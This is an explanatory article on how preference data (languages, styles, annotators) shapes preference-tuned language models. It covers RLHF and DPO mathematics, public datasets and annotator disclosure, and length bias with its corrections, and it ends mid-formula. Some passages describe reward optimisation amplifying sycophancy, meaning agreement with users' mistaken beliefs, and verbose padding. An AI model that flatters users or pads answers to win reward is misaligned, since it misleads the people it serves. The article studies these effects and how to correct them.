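# How the language, style and annotators of preference data shape preference-tuned language models

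## How preference tuning turns comparisons into behaviour

Preference tuning is a late stage in the training of chat models, in which a model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers first pretrain the model to continue text from a very large corpus, then train it to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and finally tune it on preferences. Preference data consist of prompts, two or more candidate answers to each, and a label for the answer preferred by an annotator, who can be a person or another AI model. The best-known version of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used in 2022 to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

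Developers use preferences when a task has no answer key. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert points out that judging is far easier than writing, since someone who could not write a good poem can still pick the better of two. Every preference dataset has prompts in particular languages, answers in particular styles, and annotators with their own reading habits. All of these can influence the tuned model, sometimes faintly and sometimes far more strongly than their presence in the data would suggest.

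### One comparison, from prompt to label

A developer's choice of prompts determines which languages and subjects the comparisons cover. If the prompts are all English forum posts to be summarised, for example, the comparisons give no direct evidence on how to summarise a Tamil court ruling.

The SFT model then writes two summaries, sampled at random from the answers it would ordinarily give. The annotator can only choose between these two, so the model's style limits which styles the annotator can favour. For example, if neither summary is short, the annotator can't choose a short one.

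Next the annotator reads both responses and picks one. The rating form determines how much of their preference is recorded. Lambert describes an eight-point scale without ties in Anthropic's early research, a five-point scale with a tie on a public comparison site, and a thumbs up or down in many products. Nearly every training team then reduces graded rankings to "chosen" and "rejected", so slight and overwhelming preferences count equally. Disagreement between annotators is usually lost too, because most datasets have a single rater per comparison or publish only the majority verdict, as Chen, Malladi and colleagues noted in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024). A single record therefore looks the same whether 60% or 100% of people would have agreed with it, and the difference shows up only across many similar records.

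A single preference label combines everything that influenced the annotator's choice. Lambert's list of these influences includes helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, the annotator's culture and the interface.

### From labels to scores

To learn from many such labels, a developer needs a model of how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between two scores:

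$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. A reward model is a network, often a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer, that outputs such a score. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

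where $y_w$ is the chosen ("winning") answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and the average runs over the dataset.

Only differences between answers to the same prompt appear in this loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proved in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that adding the same amount to every answer's score changes neither the predicted choices nor the tuned model. A feature that both answers share therefore cancels out, so pairs of bulleted English answers carry no direct information about whether bullets help or how an answer in another language should read. Training also assigns a score to any feature that differs consistently between chosen and rejected answers, even if no annotator meant to reward it.

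The assumption is only approximate. Raheja and Pochhi's (2026) survey of these methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, lists two ways it fails. People's choices are sometimes circular (they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A), and annotators differ from one another, while the formula pools them all on one scale.

### From scores to behaviour

The model now has to shift toward answers that score well. If it simply maximised the score, the outcome would be extreme. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives the case of annotators who split 51% to 49% between two answers. The reward model scores the first slightly higher, and a model that maximises reward with no restraint gives the first answer every time. Developers therefore charge a price for moving away from the starting model. Write $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer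 $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the same probability in the starting model, usually the SFT model. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behaviour diverges. β sets the penalty per unit of divergence, so a small β penalises drift only lightly.

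This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. This $\pi^*$ maximises the objective because, for each prompt, the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the ideal tuned model is the starting model with each answer reweighted by an exponential of its score. An answer that has zero probability under the starting model still has zero probability after tuning, whatever its score.

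Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, turns this solution around. Solving for the score gives $\beta\,[\log\rho^*(y)+\log Z(x)]$, where $\rho^*(y)$ is the ideal model's probability of giving the answer divided by the starting model's. In the Bradley-Terry formula the $Z(x)$ terms cancel, because both answers belong to the same prompt. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, with no separate reward model. Let $\rho(y)=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the factor by which tuning has changed an answer's probability. The loss is then

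$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have the largest effect.

In theory, RLHF and DPO lead to the same model, though later work has narrowed this claim. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that they share an optimum only under a condition that can fail. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) examines the case where a language model is too limited to represent the ideal solution. RLHF then still finds the best model available, while DPO can produce a worse one.

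### A 60:40 taste

Because the optimum depends exponentially on reward, a slight preference among annotators can greatly change a model's behaviour. Suppose annotators choose the answer with some surface feature, such as a closing offer of further help, 60% of the time when all else is equal. The Bradley-Terry model fits this with a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. At β = 0.1, dividing the gap by β gives 4.05, so the optimum multiplies the odds of the feature by exp(4.05), or about 58. If the model showed the feature half the time before tuning, its odds rise from 1 to 1 to 58 to 1, and it now shows the feature about 98% of the time.

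Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, if a share α of raters prefers one answer to another, perfect optimisation multiplies the odds that the model gives that answer rather than the other by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$. The table applies this rule to a feature that starts at 50%.

| Annotators' split | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51:49 | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
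| 60:40 | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80:20 | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Only β = 1 reproduces the annotators' own proportions, and the values used in practice are usually much lower. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries. The result also depends on how common a feature is in the starting model's answers. If annotators preferred a feature 60:40 and β were 0.1, a feature present in 1% of those answers would rise to about 37%.

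Amplification can be useful. If 60% of annotators choose the correct answer and the rest make mistakes, a model that gives that answer 98% of the time is a success. Slocum and colleagues compare this effect to a majority vote that filters out random error. But the formula doesn't distinguish mistakes from differences in taste. *Verbalized Sampling* finds that annotators systematically favour familiar text, and attributes much of the sameness of tuned models' output to this taste.

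The 98% rests on assumptions that real training only partly meets. One is that the reward model has enough labels to fit the gap exactly. Another is that the feature is independent of everything else in the answer, so that answers with and without it are otherwise equally good. When it isn't independent, its frequency also depends on how the reward model scores whatever tends to accompany it. For example, a closing offer that appears mostly in poor answers can become rarer even though annotators like it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the exact change in how often any behaviour occurs as the behaviour's covariance with exp(r/β) across the starting model's answers, divided by $Z(x)$.

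They also tested the direction of the effect on real reward models, using agreement with a user's mistaken belief as the behaviour. For each prompt, they scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, then sorted the prompts by which group scored higher on average. Next, they drew N answers per prompt from an SFT model and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement became more frequent on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and rarer on prompts where correcting answers had. Because this method selects among finished answers instead of training the model, the results support the predicted direction of the effect but don't establish its size.

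The size depends on the remaining assumption, that optimisation is complete, and in practice it is far from complete. Chen and colleagues used DPO to train three models, small and old by present standards, on Anthropic's dialogue preferences. They show one run in detail, on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. At the point of lowest validation loss, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it ranked wrongly at the start. A developer would normally stop training there, because the model began to overfit beyond that point.

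This happens because the loss measures change from the starting model, not the final ranking. If the starting model gives the rejected answer $e^c$ times the probability of the chosen one, the ranking flips only once the loss on that pair drops below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. Every pair starts at a loss of 0.69. With β = 0.1, the loss must fall below 0.31 when c = 10, which is feasible, but below 0.007 when c = 50.

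Training therefore pulls a model toward 98%, but that figure is not a forecast of where a given model will stop. Surface features may still shift further in that direction than the pair-by-pair results suggest, because a closing offer or a bulleted list can recur in thousands of pairs, each pushing the same way, while the wording of a particular answer occurs in only one. The preference for longer answers is the best-documented case.

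### Online and offline methods

DPO in its original form is an offline method, meaning that it trains on a fixed set of pairs, which another model may have written. Online methods score new answers that the model writes during training. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the long-standing online method, and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) simplifies it by comparing each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. According to Raheja and Pochhi, offline methods reach the best model only if the preference data covers every kind of answer that a model might give, while online methods need coverage only of the answers that the best model would give. But an online reward model scores text that no annotator saw, so any preference it learned from the labels also affects how it scores new answers.

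Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2023 that DPO slightly outperformed PPO on Reddit summaries, winning 61% of comparisons with human-written summaries to PPO's 57%. More recent results favour online training. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and used the same reward model to label answers in every run. On a standard chat benchmark, the starting model scored 27.3%. Offline DPO raised the score to 53.2%, GRPO to 75.2% and online DPO to 83.1%. Refreshing the answers every ten steps gave 81.6%. The freshness of the answers mattered more than the choice of formula, since DPO produced both the lowest and the highest scores among the trained models. *Humanline* (2025) reports that online training needs more computation, takes longer and is less stable.

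### How researchers measure the result

Those percentages are win rates, which measure how often a judge prefers a model's answer to a comparison answer for the same prompt. The judge is now usually another language model, and its preferences affect the win rate just as a human annotator's would. When Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO summaries with PPO summaries, people preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when its instructions mentioned concision and 47% when they did not, so the change in instructions reversed the winner.

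The bias that evaluators correct for most often is a preference for longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) uses a benchmark of 805 instructions, on which a GPT-4 model compares each answer with a fixed baseline. The same model's win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be as detailed as possible. The paper proposes a length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result if both answers had been equally long. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then sets the length term to zero. This narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The benchmark figures from Lanchantin and colleagues include this correction, which does not remove the judge's other biases, such as a preference for lists.

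An out-of-domain evaluation tests a model on kinds of prompts that its preference data did not contain. Rafailov and colleagues had their models, which were tuned on Reddit posts, summarise news articles. DPO's win rate against human-written summaries was 36% and PPO's was 26%, both far below their Reddit figures. The drop is hard to interpret because the human-written summaries also changed, and those for news articles may be harder to beat.

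The weakness may also have existed before preference tuning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, ran the same pair of tests on models that had received neither SFT nor preference tuning. The pretrained Llama-3.1-8B won 45% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 16% on news, a gap of 29 points. Harder comparison summaries cannot explain all of this gap, because OLMo-3-7B, another open model, was compared against the same summaries and its win rate fell by less than 3 points. After SFT on Reddit summaries alone, and before any preference tuning, Llama still had a gap of 23.5 points. Attributing a fault in a tuned model to its preference data therefore requires the same measurement from the model just before preference tuning.

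## What preference datasets contain and who labels them

Researchers need to know what a model's preference data contain to trace its behaviour to them, but the companies behind most chat models keep their data private. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, as of 2026 no openly released model had come with all of its human preference data and the methods for collecting it. Most experiments therefore rely on a few public datasets.

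### Six public datasets

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the oldest of the six datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models, saw two answers at each turn, and chose one to continue with. In part of the data, they asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest answer. In the rest, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, so training a harmless model requires reversing those labels.

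OpenAssistant and UltraFeedback followed in 2023. Volunteers built OpenAssistant, while GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, labeled UltraFeedback. PRISM (2024) recorded 1,500 people's opinions of answers from 21 models, with a focus on conversations about values. NVIDIA released HelpSteer3-Preference, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in a paper of the same name. Meta's Community Alignment is the largest of the six datasets that rely on paid human annotators. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) explains its design.

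| Dataset | Prompts | Candidate answers | Annotators | Countries | Languages | Comparisons | Individual labels released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Annotators' own | Anthropic's models | Crowdworkers; 143 in a survey | US | English | 169,352 | One per comparison, not linked to a person |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers' own | Volunteers | Volunteers | Worldwide | Several, mostly English and Spanish | Rankings of replies | No, merged rankings |
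| UltraFeedback | Existing collections | Many models | GPT-4 | None | English | Pairs built from GPT-4's scores | Yes, from one AI annotator |
| PRISM | Annotators' own | 21 models | 1,500 people | Worldwide; balanced samples for the US and UK | 99% English | 27,172 | Yes, one per prompt |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Real users' chats | 17 models | Over 6,400 people | 77 countries and regions | 80% English, plus 13 others | 40,476 | Yes, up to three per comparison |
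| Community Alignment | Preset and annotators' own | Mainly one model, asked for varied answers | 3,603 people | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | 66% non-English | 233,319 | Yes; ten or more annotators on 2,582 prompts |

Some of these counts are less certain than they look. Zhang and colleagues credit HH-RLHF with 115 annotators, but that is the size of one group that answered an anonymous survey. The survey was also answered by 28 "select" workers, who regularly received high-priority tasks. Bai and colleagues give no total headcount, and one would be misleading anyway, because at an early stage roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues' rounded counts of comparisons add up to about 162,000, while Zhang and colleagues report 169,352.

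Datasets also differ in what counts as one comparison. An HH-RLHF annotator chooses between two answers, while a Community Alignment annotator chooses one of four, which produces three pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) recounts that OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT ranked four to nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs, all of which reflect one person's taste on one prompt.

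### Five meanings of "diverse"

Dataset makers use the word "diverse" for at least five separate things:

- prompts that cover many subjects and tasks
- candidate answers that differ in content or style
- text in several languages
- annotators from different backgrounds
- labels from several people on the same prompt

A preference dataset can be diverse in some ways but not others. UltraFeedback draws its prompts from several collections and its answers from many models, but its labels all come from a single AI model judging English text. Annotators for HH-RLHF could raise any subject, but they could only choose between answers from one company's models.

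PRISM has varied annotators and models, but only one annotator per prompt. Suppose a Brazilian annotator prefers the shorter answer to her question about grief, and a British annotator prefers the longer answer to his question about immigration. The difference could come from the people or from the questions, and researchers can't tell which unless both annotators judge the same answers.

More labels per prompt also make each result more reliable. If 60% of people prefer one of two answers, a single annotator picked at random will choose the other one 40% of the time, and a majority of three will choose it 35% of the time. Even ten labels are only a rough guide to opinion on a single prompt, because the less popular answer still wins 17% of the time and ties 20% of the time.

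Community Alignment's advantage is that at least ten annotators labeled each of 2,582 prompts, compared with three to five per comparison in HelpSteer3-Preference. Zhang and colleagues call it the first preference dataset in which several annotators label the same prompt, but HelpSteer3-Preference already had this feature when it came out in March 2025. Publishing each annotator's labels separately also matters. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) point out in *Position* that HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, at first gave only the average of its annotators' scores, which hid any disagreement among them. NVIDIA later added the individual labels.

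Community Alignment also covers languages and annotators well, but its five countries include none in Africa, East Asia or the Middle East. Meta balanced only a subset of 2,215 annotators by age, gender and ethnicity, and did not balance them by education or region. For the opening turn of each conversation, one model wrote three answers under instructions to vary them, and the fourth was a default answer from Meta's Llama. Zhang and colleagues found that different models often give much the same answer, so PRISM's use of 21 models may not make its answers more varied.

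### HelpSteer3-Preference in detail

HelpSteer3-Preference covers more countries and languages than most human-labelled sets, so it is a good example of what such totals can hide. Its prompts come from ShareGPT and WildChat, two collections of real chatbot conversations. Of its comparisons, 46% are general chat, 22% coding, 20% multilingual, and 12% science and mathematics.

For the dataset as a whole, the paper reports annotators in 77 countries and regions, while a conference presentation by Wang and colleagues reports "more than 80". In the general part, 57% of annotators were in the US, 17% in the UK and 11% in Canada, so three English-speaking countries supplied 85% of them. The science part has almost the same distribution. Most of the geographic variety is in the multilingual part and in the coding part, where India supplied 20% of annotators and Egypt 15%. A model that learns everyday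 English chat from this dataset therefore learns mainly from North American and British judgements.

The multilingual part is also uneven across languages, with Chinese accounting for 30% of it and Indonesian for 2%, or about 170 comparisons (a separate dataset, IndoPref, covers Indonesian alone). Hindi, Arabic and all African languages are missing. The proportions follow those in ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users volunteered before April 2023, so they reflect who used and shared an early chatbot. Annotators were asked to justify each choice briefly in English, which probably favoured bilingual people over those who speak only the language in question.

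Language also overlaps with the company managing the annotators, which affects labels too. Scale AI, a data-labelling firm, managed the general, science and coding parts, and Translated, a translation company, managed the multilingual part. Scale AI's annotators mostly gave clear verdicts, while the multilingual labels cluster around no preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the firms may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts, which came from ShareGPT, may have been easier and so produced more similar answers. The source of the prompts can't be the whole explanation, because the coding prompts also came from ShareGPT and annotators still gave clear verdicts on them. NVIDIA left ties out when it trained its reward models, so the non-English share of the training data is probably below 20%.

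A further step removes disagreement. Annotators scored each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). NVIDIA then kept the three scores closest to one another and discarded the whole comparison if those differed by more than 2. Suppose five annotators give −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2. The procedure drops the two negative scores and averages the others to 1.67, which rounds to 2, a fairly clear preference for the second answer. Two of the five annotators strongly disagreed, but the released data omits their scores because NVIDIA publishes at most three per comparison. Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and attribute it partly to this filter, so the figure overstates how much the original annotators agreed.

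The guidelines required annotators to skip prompts that asked for medical, legal or financial advice, were unsafe, or needed recent knowledge. These exclusions are sensible for a public dataset, but they leave out subjects that people often ask chatbots about and where local rules and customs differ.

### What developers disclose about their annotators

Developers can shape a preference dataset through their choice of annotators. For HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues tried workers from outside the US but judged their data considerably worse, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. They then selected the most prolific workers and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. This favours people whose English impresses the researchers, whether or not their preferences are typical. The researchers still agreed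 with the crowdworkers' labels only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

According to Chalkidis, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork, and selected them largely for agreement with its own researchers on rankings and on what counts as sensitive content. This makes the labels more consistent, but it also brings them closer to the researchers' own views.

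OpenAI and Anthropic both published these choices in 2022, along with annotator demographics. About half of OpenAI's annotators were Southeast Asian and 17% were American. Three-quarters were under 35, and about 90% had a university degree. Of the 143 people in Anthropic's survey, 113 were White and two were Hispanic.

Such detail soon became rare. Chalkidis searched the public documents on six model families, two from Google and one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5 in August 2025. He found nothing further on how OpenAI recruits annotators for GPT-4 and its successors. Anthropic disclosed in its Claude 3 and Claude 4 documents that outside platforms manage its data workers, but didn't describe the workers. In 2023, Meta described testing Llama 2 annotators on reading, writing and grading, but it may have tested only those who wrote example answers. Google reported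 considering gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" projects, but it is unclear whether these included preference labelling.

Xu and colleagues, citing this audit, write that developers of major models "virtually stopped reporting" on annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. That fits OpenAI and Anthropic, but the developers of the other four model families never published any annotator demographics.

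Chalkidis offers several possible reasons, including commercial secrecy, a shift of attention to new capabilities, and the growing use of AI-generated labels. But Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data. Journalists have reported since 2023 that much of this work goes to people in poorer countries.

Recent disclosures about annotators are fuller for datasets than for flagship chat models. NVIDIA named its two vendors and published annotators' locations for each part of HelpSteer3-Preference. In February 2026 Meta reported that it had hired Community Alignment's annotators through a data-labelling platform and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. It also described their training, attention tests and checks on their written explanations. These details help researchers interpret the two datasets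 but don't show who labels the private data used for the companies' main products.

Academic researchers leave similar gaps. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025, which described 2,667 annotation tasks. They extracted the details with an AI model, after checking that it matched expert-reviewed answers about as well as human readers matched one another. Papers often reported how annotators were recruited and how much they labelled, but frequently omitted the annotators' language proficiency, training, pay and demographics. These omissions were especially common in studies where people evaluate a model's output, which is how researchers obtain human win rates. Reporting improved over the period.

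## How a preference for longer answers becomes verbosity

Length is the easiest surface feature to trace from the labels to the tuned model, because a program can count the words in every answer. The labels usually favor longer answers only slightly. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports that chosen answers were on average 5% longer than rejected ones in HH-RLHF and 8% longer in a set of Reddit summaries. Yet models tuned on these data with DPO wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

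Some preference for length is reasonable, since a longer answer may include a step or a caveat that a shorter one leaves out. But a preference label doesn't distinguish these useful additions from padding.

### From a slight preference to a strong one

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tracked answer length through reward modelling and PPO on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack pairs answers from the technical forum Stack Exchange and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred. RLCD has no annotators. A model wrote both answers, with instructions meant to make one better, so the preference for longer answers in RLCD comes from how the answers were generated.

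For each dataset, they trained a reward model and then used PPO to tune a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Lengths are in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the chosen one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
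| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the SFT model: PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the SFT model: PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over the SFT model: longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The reward models exaggerated the preference for longer answers in the data. On WebGPT the longer answer won barely more than half the time, but among eight answers to the same prompt, reward and length had a correlation of 0.72. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the chosen and rejected scores for every training pair over several passes through the data. Most gaps stayed near zero, so the reward model learned little from those pairs. When it scored one answer much higher than the other, it mostly favoured the longer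 one, and in the great majority of the pairs it confidently got wrong, the chosen answer was the shorter one.

Tuning then amplifies the preference, as it does a 60:40 preference for a closing offer. Unlike a closing offer, which is either present or absent, length can keep increasing. Suppose the starting model's answer lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 40, and reward rises steadily with length. If annotators prefer an answer that is 40 tokens longer 55% of the time, the reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The optimum then has a mean length that is 0.2/β standard deviations higher. At β = 0.1, this is two standard deviations, so the average answer grows to 180 tokens, longer than about 98% of the starting model's answers. The reward model now has to score answers much longer than most of those in its training data.

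### Telling detail from padding

Longer answers may win more often because they are better or only because they are longer. To separate these explanations, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length into 20-token bins and compared rewards before and after PPO within each bin. On WebGPT, only 2% of the total reward gain remained. That figure is not very reliable, because the answers before and after PPO hardly overlapped in length. But in a run where a stronger KL penalty kept the average length down to 120 tokens, still only 15% of the gain remained. On Stack, about half of the gain remained, perhaps because the SFT answers were already close to the length limit.

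They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depends on length alone:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward peaks when an answer reaches the target length $L$, which is between 120 and 250 tokens depending on the dataset. A panel of AI judges compared the resulting answers with the SFT model's, and this formula did about as well as the learned reward models on all three datasets.

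A control experiment suggests that the judges did not simply like long answers. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. Training on the length formula gave shorter answers, 118 tokens on average, but a higher win rate of 56%. Removing the KL penalty from this training lengthened answers to 167 tokens and cut the win rate to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetition because the starting model rarely repeats itself, so the trained model has to reach the target length by adding description. If so, a reward for length alone can still produce some useful detail.

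Win rates are a weak test of this because the judges also favor longer answers. Park and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison of 13-billion-parameter models in which win rates correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in an answer. Two studies from 2026 instead use questions with known correct answers, which give stronger evidence.

### Why DPO also lengthens answers

DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, but the tuned model can write longer ones. Park and colleagues tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia with DPO at three values of β and sampled 256 answers from each tuned model. These were much longer than both the chosen and the rejected answers in the training data, and a smaller β made them longer still.

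They then examined the implicit reward, $\beta\log\rho(y)$, which is the score that a DPO-tuned model in effect assigns to an answer by making it more or less probable. This score had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length accounted for 30% to 46% of its variation on answers that the tuned model wrote itself, so a check on the training data alone would have missed the bias. The bias also appeared early, with answers on HH-RLHF almost doubling in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate peaked at that point, and further training only added length and moved the model further from its starting point.

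Part of the cause is arithmetic. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm in the DPO loss is a sum with one term per token:

$$\log\rho(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$. Suppose training makes every token of an answer 1% more probable. The sum rises by about 1 for a 100-token answer and by about 3 for a 300-token answer. Training can therefore reduce the loss fastest by changing the probabilities of the longer answer's tokens, raising them if that answer was chosen and lowering them if it was rejected.

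*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length. The paper's modified loss, which separates a preference for verbosity from the rest of the likelihood, shortened outputs by 10% to 40% while improving performance. DPO sums the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens because its derivation needs the probability of the whole answer, so any method that replaces the sum also changes what the loss optimises.

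### Four corrections and their formulas

The most direct correction subtracts a cost $\alpha$ per token from the reward, so that tuning maximises $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$ minus the usual KL penalty. Park and colleagues repeated the DPO derivation with this objective. Solving for the reward now leaves an extra $\alpha|y|$, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)} + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right)\right]$$

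The length term acts as a penalty despite its plus sign, because it attributes part of the annotator's choice to length. With α = 0.01, a chosen answer that is 50 tokens longer makes the value inside the sigmoid 0.5 before any training. The formula therefore gives that choice a 62% probability, and the pair's gradient in the first training step is about 24% smaller than in ordinary DPO. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the gradient is about 24% larger.

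The penalty cut length substantially at a given β, without a statistically significant change in win rate. The judge, GPT-4, tends to favour long answers, so much of the removed text was probably padding. The penalty also let a model drift further from its starting point without becoming verbose. Penalised runs at a low β matched the average length of unpenalised runs at β = 0.5, and their win rates were close to 20% better on dialogue and 15% better on summaries. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds the same length term to a loss that also allows for wrong labels and for overrated answers unlike those in the data.

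A length penalty worked less reliably with PPO. When Singhal and colleagues added one to the reward, training did not increase the reward on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, answers shrank from 94 to 72 tokens but beat ordinary PPO's answers in only 44% of comparisons.

Another approach normalises the score by length. SimPO, a 2024 variant of DPO, uses the average log-probability per token. Raheja and Pochhi give its loss as

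$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

where γ is a margin by which the chosen answer should lead. A 300-token answer no longer counts three times as much as a 100-token one. But the loss also omits $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so nothing in it measures how far the model has moved from its starting point.

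SamPO, also from 2024, keeps both the starting model and the sum. If one answer has 80 tokens and the other 200, it uses all 80 from the shorter answer and a random 80 from the longer one, redrawn at every step. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, report that SamPO samples instead of averaging because an average shrinks the reward and so changes the effect of a given β.

Developers can also balance the data. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until, for every size of length gap, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. The results differed greatly between datasets:

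- On Stack, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The tuned model's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before PPO, and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO.
- On WebGPT, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model then picked the chosen answer only 52.6% of the time, little better than chance.
- On RLCD, the correlation hardly moved, from 0.67 to 0.62.

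Balanced data therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward model will ignore length, and it may leave the model little else to learn. Adding pairs that set a relevant answer against an answer to a different prompt worked more consistently, lowering the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 on all three datasets with no loss of accuracy.

The last correction applies to evaluation and leaves the model as it is. In simplified notation, the regression that Dubois and colleagues use for the length-controlled win rate is

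$$P(\text{model wins on } x) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

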